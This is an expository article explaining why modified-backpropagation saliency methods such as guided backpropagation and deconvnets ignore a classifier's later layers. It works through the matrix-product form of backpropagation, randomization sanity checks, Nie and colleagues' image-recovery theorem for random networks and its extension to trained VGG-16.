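# Why modified backpropagation ignores a network's later layers

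## How saliency maps are computed backwards, and what it means to ignore later layers

An image classifier takes a picture's pixels and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as tabby cat, panda or speedboat. A saliency map traces one of those scores back to the picture, giving every pixel a number for how much it mattered to the score. People usually view the map as a second image with the important pixels highlighted. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) mentions one project that used saliency maps to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and another that used them to improve the classification of whale sounds.

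Many saliency methods run the network in reverse. They start from the score of one class and pass a quantity called relevance back through the layers to the pixels. The oldest of these methods passes back the ordinary gradient. Modified backpropagation replaces the gradient's rule at some layers with another one, which produces much cleaner maps. By 2018, two research groups had shown that some of these cleaner maps hardly change when random numbers replace the weights of the network's last layers, or when the method explains a different class. The explanation depends on products of matrices, so the first step is to write the network in that form.

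### The network as a chain of matrices

Write the image as one long vector $x$ and set $h_0 = x$. In a feed-forward ReLU network with $n$ layers, each layer below the last multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then sets every negative result to zero:

$$h_l = [W_l h_{l-1}]^+ , \qquad l = 1, \dots, n-1.$$

The bracket with the plus sign is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each entry of $h_l$ is the activation of one neuron, and a neuron is active if its activation is above zero. Layers usually add a constant, the bias, before the ReLU, but one can fold it into $W_l$ by giving the layer an extra input that always equals 1. The last layer has no ReLU and returns the logits $f(x) = W_n h_{n-1}$, one raw score per class, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Saliency methods generally start from the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman preferred it in *Deep Inside Convolutional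 Networks* (2013) because a drop in the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability.

Convolutional layers fit the same formula. Such a layer applies a set of small filters to every patch of the picture. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the $j$-th patch as $D_j x$, where the matrix $D_j$ cuts the right pixels out of the image. Filter $w^{(i)}$ responds to that patch with $w^{(i)T} D_j x$, so one row of $W_1$ is $w^{(i)T} D_j$, which has the filter's numbers in the columns that belong to the patch and zeros everywhere else. In one of their test networks, the image consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers and a filter covers 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 of them, so all but 147 entries in each row are zero. The rows for one filter at different positions contain the same 147 numbers, shifted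 to different columns. This sparsity is called local connections, whereas in a dense layer every neuron has a weight for every input.

For any particular image, max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, also becomes a matrix, with a 1 for each value it keeps and zeros elsewhere. A residual connection becomes a matrix too. It adds a layer's input to its output, which adds an identity matrix to the layer's derivative.

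### The gradient as a product

For a particular image, every ReLU either passes its value on or blocks it. Let $M_l$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron of layer $l$ and a 0 for each inactive one. Then $h_l = M_l W_l h_{l-1}$ holds exactly, and the whole network collapses into

$$f(x) = W_n M_{n-1} W_{n-1} \cdots M_1 W_1 x.$$

A change in $x$ too small to switch any neuron on or off leaves all the $M_l$ as they were. Near $x$ the network is therefore a linear function, and the gradient of the $k$-th logit is the $k$-th row of that long product, turned into a column:

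$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1 \, W_2^T M_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^T M_{n-1} \, W_n^T v_k .$$

Here $v_k$ is the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Backpropagation evaluates the product from the right. It sets $r_n = v_k$ and then repeats

$$r_{l-1} = Z_l r_l , \qquad Z_l = W_l^T M_l ,$$

with $M_n$ equal to the identity, since the last layer has no ReLU. The vector $r_l$ is the relevance at layer $l$, and multiplication by $M_l$ is the forward ReLU mask: it zeroes the backward signal at every neuron that was inactive on the way up. At the bottom, $r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n r_n$ has one entry per pixel and colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude over the three channels as the pixel's score. A single backward pass is enough for one class, which is part of the method's appeal. Other linear rules keep the same chain and put different relevance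 matrices $Z_l$ into it.

The class appears only in $W_n^T v_k$, which is the $k$-th row of $W_n$. The matrices to the left of it, including the masks, are the same for all classes. In a network with a thousand classes, their product therefore computes all thousand gradient maps, each from a different starting vector.

The weights of a later layer $j$ appear in the product as the factor $W_j^T$. They also affect the masks $M_j, \dots, M_{n-1}$, because they help determine which neurons at layer $j$ and above are active, but they don't affect the factors below layer $j$. The last matrix, $W_n$, affects no mask, so replacing it changes only the vector at the right-hand end of the product.

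A network with two pixels and two classes is enough to see the later weights at work. Take

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden activations are 1 and 3, and both neurons are active. The logits are 1 and 2, so the network picks class 2. The gradient is $(1, -1)$ for class 1 and $(0, 2)$ for class 2, so the score of class 2 depends only on the second pixel. If we change the second row of $W_2$ from $(-1, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, the network still picks class 2, now with a logit of 4, but the gradient for class 2 becomes $(2, 0)$. The score of class 2 now depends only on the first pixel, even though the picture, the first layer and the prediction are the same.

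In both cases, the gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of $W_1$, whose coefficients come from the later layers. This holds for networks of any size. In a convolutional network, the gradient map is a sum of first-layer filters, each placed at the patch where it was active and multiplied by its coefficient in $r_1$, which is propagated back from the later layers. The later layers affect the map only through these coefficients, with or without pooling.

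### Why people changed the rule

Gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) considers three possible reasons. The scattered pixels may really be central to how the network classifies the image. An important feature may saturate the score, so that its overall effect is large but its local derivative is small. Or the derivative may fluctuate at scales too fine to be meaningful. The paper gives some direct evidence for the third explanation. As an image moved along a path so short that its two ends look identical to a person, the partial derivatives at a single pixel varied widely, although the network classified every image on the path correctly.

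In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues suggested that irrelevant features passing through the ReLUs may also cause noise. They covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch contained no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, yet the gradient maps were not zero there. So at least some of the noise is uninformative. Kim and colleagues don't claim that all of it is, and how much remains an open question.

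Modified backward rules were in use before this diagnosis. Zeiler and Fergus had already proposed the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which sends a neuron's activity back down to the pixels to show what set it off. Simonyan and colleagues noticed that it computes the gradient at every kind of layer except the ReLU, where it zeroes negative backward signals and passes positive ones, whether or not the neuron was active. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then introduced guided backpropagation, which zeroes a signal if it is negative or if the neuron was inactive. The deconvnet normally relies on a record of which inputs won at max-pooling, and it gave poor pictures for their network, which had no max-pooling. They blocked negative signals because these come from neurons that lower the activation under study. They also pointed out that neither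 method yields a true gradient, only an "imputed version" of one.

Another group of methods started from linear models. If $y = w^T x$, input $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. These methods are based on the idea that a deep network could be explained by applying this decomposition layer by layer. Keeping only the positive contributions gives the z+ rule, which passes relevance down as positive evidence for the class.

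| Family | Methods | What changes on the way down | Form of the backward step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectify the backward signal | Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | Negative entries of the signal become zero at each ReLU | Not linear: which entries vanish depends on the signal itself |
| Pass on positive contributions | The z+ rule, which underlies deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one setting of layer-wise relevance propagation | A neuron shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions | Linear: for a given image, one nonnegative matrix $Z_l$ per layer |

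The property in the last column determines whether theorems about matrix products apply directly. They apply to the z+ rule because it keeps the product $r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n r_n$. Rectification breaks up the product because no fixed matrix can represent a step that clips each entry of a signal according to its sign.

### Two kinds of insensitivity

A saliency map is weight-insensitive if it barely changes when random values replace the weights of later layers. It is class-insensitive if it barely changes when the method explains a different class. Both definitions apply to the normalized map because software rescales a map before displaying it, so a change in the weights that only doubles every pixel's score doesn't change the picture.

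The two properties are closely related because the class determines which row of $W_n$ is used. If randomizing the last layer doesn't change a method's maps, then the maps for "cat" and "dog" both match the map that a random row would give, so they match each other. The converse can fail, because a method might return the same map for every class of the trained network but a different map once the layers further down are randomized.

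Class-insensitivity was the easier of the two to notice. Smilkov and colleagues took photographs of two objects, computed a map for each object's class and subtracted one map from the other. Guided backpropagation seemed to separate the classes least of all the methods they compared, and they left the reason unexplained. Nie and colleagues saw the same insensitivity with a photograph of a tabby cat. When they switched from the top-scoring logit to two others picked at random, the gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps barely changed.

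A saliency map that ignores the last layer can look right even when it is wrong. The classes differ only in the last layer, where each logit is a different weighting of the same activations $h_{n-1}$. In the two-pixel network, a method that gives the same map before and after the change in $W_2$ must be wrong in at least one of the two cases, and the map doesn't show which. At best, such a map shows what the lower layers pass to the last layer, but not how the last layer uses it.

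Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output. If one of these invariances conflicts with a task, the method is unfit for that task. For example, an edge detector uses neither the model nor the training data, yet it produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Sixt and colleagues grant, however, that maps which depend only on early layers may be adequate for the Alzheimer's scans, where local, low-level features are predictive and the image contains no competing evidence for another class.

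### Randomizing from the top down

The observation that called for a theory came from a test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced as cascading randomization, often called top-down randomization. They computed a trained network's saliency map for an image, replaced the last layer's weights with random values, and computed the map again. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained, comparing each new map with the original by rank correlation or a measure of visual similarity. For Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps, one block at a time. As a control, they also randomized single layers while keeping all the others trained. Gradient maps changed under randomization and guided backpropagation maps did not, although Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code accounted for the invariance to randomizing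 the early layers.

Whether a method passes the test depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label, and guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on them. This is a good reason not to treat one failed test as conclusive, but it does not explain the failures on ordinary photographs.

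*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) conjectured that if a network is split into lower layers $g$ and upper layers $f$, the saliency map is essentially a function of $g(x)$ alone, because low-level features dominate the map. This describes the finding but doesn't identify the step in the computation at which the upper layers stop affecting the map. Later theories do, but each tends to cover only one family of methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) objected that the explanation for guided backpropagation does not extend to the z+ rule, or vice versa.

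Both families of modified rules use the later weights, which makes it hard to spot the step where their influence is lost. Guided backpropagation multiplies by $W_n^T$, then by $W_{n-1}^T$, and so on down to the pixels, and the z+ rule builds a matrix from the weights of each layer. Replacing $W_n$ with random numbers therefore generally changes the vector $r_{n-1}$, which the rest of the backward pass works from. This change leads to a different map under the plain gradient, but to nearly the same map under the modified rules.

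## Guided backpropagation and deconvnets in a random network

The gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation differ only at the ReLUs, so the ReLUs are the place to look for why the later layers lose their influence. Nie and colleagues calculated what happens there in a network whose weights are all random. This case is useful because top-down randomization ends at such a network, and averages over random weights are easy enough to calculate by hand. Those averages imply that guided backpropagation returns something close to the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain.

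### Three rules at a ReLU

In the backward pass, the two numbers that matter at each neuron are the value that entered its ReLU (the forward input) and the signal from the layer above (the backward signal). Suppose three neurons have forward inputs (2, −1, 3) and backward signals (−4, 5, 6).

| Rule | What passes | Result | Backward step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Signals at active neurons | (−4, 0, 6) | $r_{l-1} = W_l^T M_l r_l$ |
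| Deconvnet | Positive signals | (0, 5, 6) | $r_{l-1} = W_l^T [r_l]^+$ |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive signals at active neurons | (0, 0, 6) | $r_{l-1} = W_l^T M_l [r_l]^+$ |

The −4 at the first neuron means that a slightly higher activation there would lower the class score. Of the three rules, only the gradient keeps this information. The second neuron was inactive, so a small change in its input would not affect the score, yet the deconvnet passes on its 5. Guided backpropagation applies both the forward ReLU mask and the backward ReLU. Springenberg and colleagues chose the name because the backward ReLU adds a guidance signal from the higher layers to ordinary backpropagation.

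The mask $M_l$ is missing from the deconvnet's formula, so the deconvnet's ReLU rule doesn't use the image at all.

### What one random convolutional layer gives back

Nie and colleagues start with a small network made of a convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a dense layer that outputs the logits. They call this a three-layer network because they count the input as a layer, but in the notation used here $n = 2$. The network has no biases, and the entries of both weight matrices are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

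Let $y_j = D_j x$ be the $j$-th patch of the image, with $p$ numbers in it. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if filter $w^{(i)}$ is active at that patch, meaning $w^{(i)T} y_j > 0$, and 0 otherwise. Finally, let $u_{ij}$ be the weight that connects this neuron to the logit under explanation. The $u_{ij}$ are the entries of $r_1 = W_2^T v_k$, and the class enters the calculation only through them. All three methods then produce a map of the form

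$$r_0 = \sum_j D_j^T \sum_{i=1}^{N} t_{ij}\, w^{(i)}, \qquad t_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij}\,u_{ij} & \text{gradient} \\ [u_{ij}]^+ & \text{deconvnet} \\ a_{ij}\,[u_{ij}]^+ & \text{guided backpropagation.} \end{cases}$$

The matrix $D_j^T$ places $p$ numbers at the position of patch $j$ in an image that is zero elsewhere. So each method takes a weighted sum of the filters at every patch, using its own coefficients, and combines these sums into one image.

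For guided backpropagation with many filters, the inner sum comes close to $N$ times its average. The top weight $u_{ij}$ is independent of the filter, and $a_{ij}$ depends only on the filter and the patch, so the average splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_{ij}[u_{ij}]^+ w^{(i)}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[[u_{ij}]^+\big] \; \mathbb{E}\big[a_{ij} w^{(i)}\big].$$

In the factor with the top weights, the negative half of the draws become zero, and the positive half bring the average to $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4c$. This positive constant is the same for every class because the rows of $W_2$ for "cat" and "dog" come from the same distribution.

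For the factor with the filters, split each filter into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it:

$$w = s\,\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|} + w_\perp .$$

The neuron is active exactly when $s > 0$. The part $w_\perp$ has no bearing on that and is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so it averages to zero. The number $s$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $c$, and its positive half again contributes $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The active filters therefore average to a vector along the patch:

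$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_{ij} w^{(i)}\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}.$$

This step requires only that the filters point in every direction equally often, and Zheng and colleagues later proved the result under this weaker assumption. Trained filters don't satisfy even this assumption, so a trained network needs a separate argument.

Putting the two factors together gives

$$r_0 \approx \frac{N c^2}{2\pi} \sum_j D_j^T \frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}.$$

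Each patch returns to the place it came from, scaled to length one. If all patches had the same length and every pixel lay in the same number of patches, the sum would be a multiple of $x$. Nie and colleagues state their theorem in that form, with the guided backpropagation map of any logit approximately equal to the input image after normalization. Leon Sixt, the first author of *When Explanations Lie*, pointed out an error in their proof, and the constants above are the corrected ones.

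A toy case with patches of two pixels shows the mechanism without taking any limits. The patch is (1, 0), and the eight filters have length one and are spaced evenly around a circle, starting at 22.5°. Four of them are active: (0.924, 0.383), (0.383, 0.924), (0.924, −0.383) and (0.383, −0.924). Class A has the weights +1, −1, −1, +1 on these four neurons, and class B has the opposite weights. Guided backpropagation adds the filters with positive weights and drops the others, which gives (1.307, −0.541) for class A and (1.307, 0.541) for class B. Both vectors are 22.5° from the patch, even though the classes have opposite weights. The gradient also subtracts the filters with negative weights, which gives (0, −1.082) for class A and (0, 1.082) for class B. These are exact opposites, as they should be for opposite weights, and both are perpendicular to the patch.

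The same thing happens on a larger scale in the 256-filter network that Nie and colleagues tested. At a given patch, about 128 filters are active, and about 64 of those have a positive weight for a given class. Another class also has about 64, and the two classes share only about 32. Their maps still agree because any large random sample of active filters has about the same average. Replacing the last layer with new random numbers draws another such sample.

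### Why the gradient and the deconvnet return noise

Under the gradient, the coefficient $u_{ij}$ can be positive or negative, and its average is zero. The sum therefore also averages zero, whatever the active filters have in common. Only random scatter remains, and more filters don't make the picture clearer. With guided backpropagation they do, because the sum grows in proportion to $N$ and its scatter only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$.

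The gradient map should be noisy here, because the logits of a random network depend on the pixels in a random way. The noise is therefore not evidence against the gradient.

The deconvnet rectifies the top weights, so their average is a positive constant, as in guided backpropagation. But it adds up all the filters, active or not, and their average is zero. Nie and colleagues conclude that the map is again Gaussian noise. A stronger conclusion follows without averaging, because the map, $W_1^T [W_2^T v_k]^+$, doesn't contain $x$. Two different photographs therefore give identical maps for the same class, and the same is true in deeper networks without pooling.

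Springenberg and colleagues had seen this as a possible advantage. Because their network had no max-pooling, the deconvnet could in theory show what a neuron had learned without using a particular image. It produced usable pictures for the first three layers but no recognizable structure in higher layers. They thought this was because higher neurons respond to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent them all.

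The proof for the noise contains a few errors, but none changes the conclusion. It sets $\mathbb{E}[([u]^+)^2]$ equal to $c^2$, but the correct value is $c^2/2$ because half of the draws become zero. This changes only a constant, which the normalization removes. In the gradient calculation, the proof replaces an inactive filter with its projection onto the plane perpendicular to the patch, although the mask makes the filter's contribution zero. This adds a small term that depends on the image, which the paper describes as image information buried in the noise. When the contribution is correctly set to zero, the term disappears, and the scatter at each patch has variance $Nc^4/2$ in every coordinate. The deconvnet's pixels are also not independent of each other, because the same filters recur at every patch with coefficients that are positive on average. The map is therefore patterned noise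 rather than the white noise of the theorem, but it still contains no information about the image.

To check this, Nie and colleagues used a network whose filters moved two pixels at a time and drew its weights at random from a truncated Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. They gave it the photograph of the tabby cat and used each method to explain the highest logit. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable image of the cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise.

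### What the recovered image leaves out

In this small network, the guided backpropagation map depends on the image only through the on-off values $a_{ij}$. Multiplying a patch by a positive number doesn't change these values, so the map can't reflect the patch's strength. For example, the patches (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both give (0.6, 0.8). A dim corner of a photograph comes out as strong as a bright one, so the map is closer to an image with its local contrast evened out than to the image itself. The conclusion that the map is "approximately $x$" depends on the assumption that all patches have equal length, which isn't true of photographs.

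The other assumption, that every pixel lies in the same number of patches, depends on the stride, which is the number of pixels a filter moves between patches. With a stride of one, it holds everywhere except near the border. The test network has 7 × 7 filters and a stride of two, so a pixel away from the border lies in 16, 12 or 9 patches, depending on whether its row and column numbers are odd or even. The formula then predicts a copy of the image overlaid with a grid that repeats every two pixels.

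Neither of these defects brings the class back. They distort the picture in the same way for every logit.

### How max-pooling lets the image into the deconvnet

The deconvnet produced recognizable pictures because the networks people applied it to had max-pooling. In the forward pass, it records the position of the maximum in each pooling window. Zeiler and Fergus, who present the method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), call these records "switches". In the backward pass, the deconvnet places the signal from above at the recorded position in each window. The switches depend on the image, so they supply the information that the method's ReLU rule leaves out.

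Nie and colleagues add a max-pooling layer between the ReLU and the dense layer. Active neurons have positive outputs and inactive ones output zero, so pooling selects an active neuron from any window that contains one. They then treat being selected as equivalent to being active. Under this approximation, the deconvnet's coefficient $[u_{ij}]^+$ gains the missing factor $a_{ij}$, and the deconvnet becomes guided backpropagation. Their experiment was consistent with this result. Adding pooling to the random three-layer network changed the deconvnet map from noise to a recognizable cat, while the other two maps changed little.

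Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides of their trained network with 2 × 2 max-pooling purely to obtain switches for comparing the two methods. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, unlike the deconvnet. The researchers thought that the pattern of active ReLUs replaced the switches in guided backpropagation, which fits the later derivation well.

"Won its window" and "was active" are not quite the same, however, and adding filters doesn't close the gap. An active neuron can lose to a stronger neighbour, and then it receives no signal. This affects guided backpropagation as well. Take a window with just two patches, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The filters that are active at $y_1$ and also win there average to

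$$\frac{c}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \left( \frac{y_1}{\|y_1\|} + \frac{y_1 - y_2}{\|y_1 - y_2\|} \right).$$

One of the two terms points along the patch. The other points along the difference between the patch and its neighbour, and has length one no matter how small that difference is. So under both rules, pooling exaggerates small local changes in the recovered picture.

Pooling windows with no active neuron are a problem only for the deconvnet. Every output in such an empty window is zero, but the switch still records one position as the winner. The deconvnet sends the signal to that position, where the filter points away from its patch, while guided backpropagation blocks the signal. If the four responses in a 2 × 2 window were independent, one window in sixteen would be empty. But neighbouring patches overlap and produce similar responses, so empty windows are more common, and in a perfectly uniform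 part of the image about half of the windows would be empty. Nie and colleagues conclude that the deconvnet can never recover its input perfectly, and suggest this may explain the texture-like patterns in its maps.

### Local connections and the number of filters

The theorem holds if there are enough filters. The average of $N$ random filters misses its true value by an error that shrinks with $N$ and grows with the number of coordinates. Using a bound from statistics, Nie and colleagues estimate that the number of filters has to be of the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$ for an error below $\varepsilon$. A 3 × 3 filter over three colour channels has $p = 27$, so an error of 0.1 takes about 2,700 filters. (This is in units where $c = 1$. The true average then has length 0.4, so an error of 0.1 is a quarter of it.)

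Real first layers are much smaller. The first layer of VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classification network, has 64 filters of this size. With the randomness of the top weights included, the typical error at a single patch is about $\pi\sqrt{p/N}$ times the length of the average. For 64 filters this is about 2, so the noise is about twice as strong as the picture. Overlap between patches reduces the error. Each pixel away from the border lies in nine patches, whose errors at that pixel are almost uncorrelated, so the relative error falls by a factor of three, to roughly 0.7. That should give a grainy but recognizable image.

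A fully connected layer has no patches to overlap, so $p$ is the size of the whole image. For the cat photograph, $p$ is 150,528 and $p/\varepsilon^2$ is about 15 million hidden units. Nie and colleagues used 4,096 hidden units, and all three methods, including guided backpropagation, produced noise.

They then shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and tried hidden layers of 5,000 to 70,000 units. The guided backpropagation map improved as the layer grew. It also improved in the convolutional network as they went from 8 filters to 64. The map with 64 filters was better than the fully connected one with 70,000 units, even though the filters have 9,408 weights in total and the fully connected layer has 860 million. Nie and colleagues therefore name local connections, along with the backward ReLU, as one of the two main causes of the crisp pictures.

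The size of the gap is less certain than it looks. By the same arithmetic, the relative error should be about 1.3 for 70,000 hidden units and, after overlap, about 1.4 for 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, so the two maps should have been about equally noisy. Nie and colleagues compared them by eye, and the eye averages over many more pixels in a 224 × 224 picture than in a 64 × 64 one, so some of the difference may come from picture size. The practical conclusion still holds, since nobody builds a classifier with a first layer of 860 million weights.

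### Deeper random networks

In a deeper network, the signal $r_1$ that arrives from the layers above takes the place of the top weights $u_{ij}$. The derivation carries over if $r_1$ behaves like a row of random weights, and Nie and colleagues argue that it does. Under guided backpropagation, entry $q$ of $r_1$ is

$$r_{1,q} = \sum_t (W_2)_{tq}\, m_t\, [r_{2,t}]^+ ,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if neuron $t$ of layer 2 was active and 0 otherwise. Each term multiplies a weight with mean zero by a coefficient that is never negative. In a wide layer, a single weight has very little effect on whether its neuron is active, so they treat the weight and the coefficient as independent. By the central limit theorem, $r_{1,q}$ is then approximately Gaussian with mean zero. Different entries are uncorrelated because they use different weights.

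The same reasoning applies at every layer. The signal that reaches a ReLU from above is centred on zero, and the backward ReLU removes its negative half, leaving a positive average that doesn't depend on the class. New weights in later layers change which entries survive, but not this average, which produces the image at the input.

The independence is only approximate, in two ways that matter. Most of VGG-16's layers are convolutional, so neighbouring entries of $r_1$ share weights, whereas the proof assumes that every entry of every weight matrix is drawn separately. The proof also neglects an effect at the second layer that the theorem relies on at the first. The first layer's active filters point slightly towards their patch, and the recovered image is the sum of these slight biases over many filters. The second layer must have a similar bias, which gives $r_1$ a component along $h_1$,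 the activations of the first layer. If the two layers are dense and equally wide, this component is about a third as long as the random part, which is too large to ignore.

Fortunately, the neglected component works in the theorem's favour. If the backward signal at the first layer were $h_1$ itself, the map would be $W_1^T h_1$. The filters at a patch would then average to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[[w^T y_j]^+ \, w\big] = \frac{c^2}{2}\, y_j ,$$

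which is the patch again, this time with its original strength. The component along $h_1$ doesn't depend on the class either. A deep random network may therefore reproduce the photograph somewhat more faithfully than the three-layer formula suggests.

In a random VGG-16, Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the cat photograph in fine detail, while the gradient produced noise. Photographs of a dog, a panda, a forest and a mastiff gave similar results. To measure how much the maps depend on the class, they picked two logits at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and computed the distance between the two logits' maps. In the random VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. They did not measure how closely the maps match the input, so the evidence that these methods recover the image is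 visual.

A random ResNet-50 behaved much like VGG-16 but added a grid-like texture to the maps. Nie and colleagues conjecture that its residual connections cause the texture, but leave the question open. Uneven coverage could also cause it. ResNet-50's first layer has 7 × 7 filters with a stride of two, the same combination that should produce a grid in the three-layer network, whereas VGG-16's small filters move one pixel at a time.

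### Earlier work on inverting random networks

Researchers already knew that an untrained convolutional network preserves much of its input. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) used networks with random weights to synthesize textures and to redraw photographs in the style of artworks. Their textures were almost indistinguishable from those made with a trained network. But these methods start from the activations of whole layers, which record the image in detail. Guided backpropagation starts from a single 1 in the position of a class, and the image enters only through the pattern of active neurons and pooling switches, so it is more surprising that this pattern is enough to recover the image.

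He, Wang and colleagues (2017) provide a closer parallel in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*. They passed an image through a VGG-16 with random weights, then through a second random network with the layers in reverse order. Without any training, the outlines of a cat were still visible after a round trip through the first three blocks of layers, and a very rough contour was visible after a round trip through the first four. Connecting the image directly to one of the deeper blocks gave pictures of similar quality, so the width of the layers mattered much more than the depth.

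They also varied the number of channels from 4 to 2,048, testing 30 random networks per setting on 50 ImageNet photographs. With more channels, the output resembled the input more closely, and more filters have the same effect in the theorem for guided backpropagation. But the recovery was cruder, as the networks lost the colours and some outputs were negatives, whose brightness the researchers inverted before scoring them. One likely reason is that the downward weights were unrelated to the upward ones, whereas guided backpropagation uses the same filters in both directions.

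When He and colleagues trained the downward network instead, it reconstructed images better from a random VGG-16 than from a trained one, and the gap grew with depth. They interpreted this to mean that training for classification discards information the classifier doesn't need. The difference was very small in AlexNet, an older and smaller network. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares pretrained and random layers on the same input patches, also reports that the difference varies by model.

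*Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) offers a theory for reconstructing a layer's input with its transposed weights. The reconstruction is exact in the simplest case, where the rows of $W$ form an orthonormal basis and the layer also contains the negative of every filter. The layer then outputs $[Wx]^+$ and $[-Wx]^+$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $Wx$, and multiplying by $W^T$ gives $x$.

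For random Gaussian filters they proved an approximate version. If the filters are large enough and the input has enough channels, then with high probability $W^T$ nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors like those max-pooling produces, which have at most one nonzero entry per filter. This bounds the reconstruction error for a single layer. The result assumes that the image is a sparse combination of the layer's filters, and like the exact case it allows activations of either sign. Nie and colleagues need neither assumption for guided backpropagation, but they recover only the direction of each patch.

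## Guided backpropagation and deconvnets in a trained network

The image-recovery theorem assumes that filters point in every direction equally often, and training breaks this assumption. In a trained VGG-16, the guided backpropagation map of the tabby cat keeps the outlines but loses some of the background, and it still barely changes from class to class. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. They attribute the lost background to the convolutional layers and the insensitivity to class to the dense layers above them. Their argument is less rigorous than the theorem, and parts of it rest on very little data.

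### Patches that activate no filter

At each patch, guided backpropagation adds up the active filters, weighted by positive coefficients. If no filter is active, the map is blank at that patch. Nie and colleagues call the set of such patches a dead zone. Without biases, patch $y_j$ is in the dead zone when $w^{(i)T} y_j \le 0$ for every filter $i$.

Random filters leave practically no dead zone. Each one is active at a given patch with probability one half, so 64 independent filters are all inactive there with probability $2^{-64}$. Filters that point in similar directions can leave a large dead zone. For example, three filters in the plane at −30°, 0° and 30° are each active only for patches less than 90° away, so patches between 120° and 240°, a third of all directions, activate none of them.

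Trained first-layer filters resemble edge detectors, whose positive and negative weights roughly cancel on a patch of uniform colour. Their response to clear sky is therefore close to the bias, and a negative bias switches the neuron off. Higher layers respond to more specific patterns and remove more of the picture. A patch can appear in the map only if a chain of active neurons connects it to the logit. Where a patch appears, the map shows a positive mixture of the filters that were active there, which looks like an edge if the filters are edge detectors.

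Nie and colleagues support this account with a two-dimensional drawing and the known shape of first-layer filters, but they don't count how many patches of a photograph fall into a dead zone. The account fits guided backpropagation better than the deconvnet, because the deconvnet still sends a signal into pooling windows with no active neuron, so a dead patch need not go blank.

### Why every class gets the same filtered image

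VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. The first dense layer, fc1, has 4,096 neurons, each with 25,088 weights. Write $w_m$ for the weights of neuron $m$, and let $c_{km}$ be the signal that guided backpropagation passes through that neuron when it explains class $k$. The backward ReLU and the forward mask ensure that $c_{km} \ge 0$, with zero for inactive neurons. The vector that reaches the convolutional layers from above is therefore

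$$q_k = \sum_{m=1}^{4096} c_{km}\, w_m .$$

Let $G$ stand for the rest of the backward pass, through pooling and the convolutional layers down to the pixels. It depends on the image through the masks and switches, but the class enters only through $q_k$. All of this is exact. Nie and colleagues then argue, in effect, that

$$r_0 = G\Big(\sum_m c_{km}\, w_m\Big) \;\approx\; \sum_m c_{km}\, G(w_m) \;\approx\; \Big(\sum_m c_{km}\Big) F(x),$$

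where $F(x)$ is the filtered image that any single fc1 neuron would produce. The sum in the last bracket is a positive number, and normalization removes it. What remains doesn't contain $k$, so every class gets the same map. (The paper prints the normalizing factor upside down: the step requires division by the sum.)

The plain gradient's coefficients can also be negative, so its sum can cancel what the neurons' maps have in common and keep their differences, which contain the information about the class.

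Neither approximation has been proved. The left one appears in the paper as an equality, which would be correct if $G$ were linear. But $G$ contains a backward ReLU at every convolutional layer, and clipping a sum is not the same as summing clipped values. If two fc1 neurons send 3 and −2 to the same place, clipping each value before adding gives 3, while clipping their sum gives 1. Because of this clipping, Sixt and colleagues treat guided backpropagation as failing in a different way from the z+ rule.

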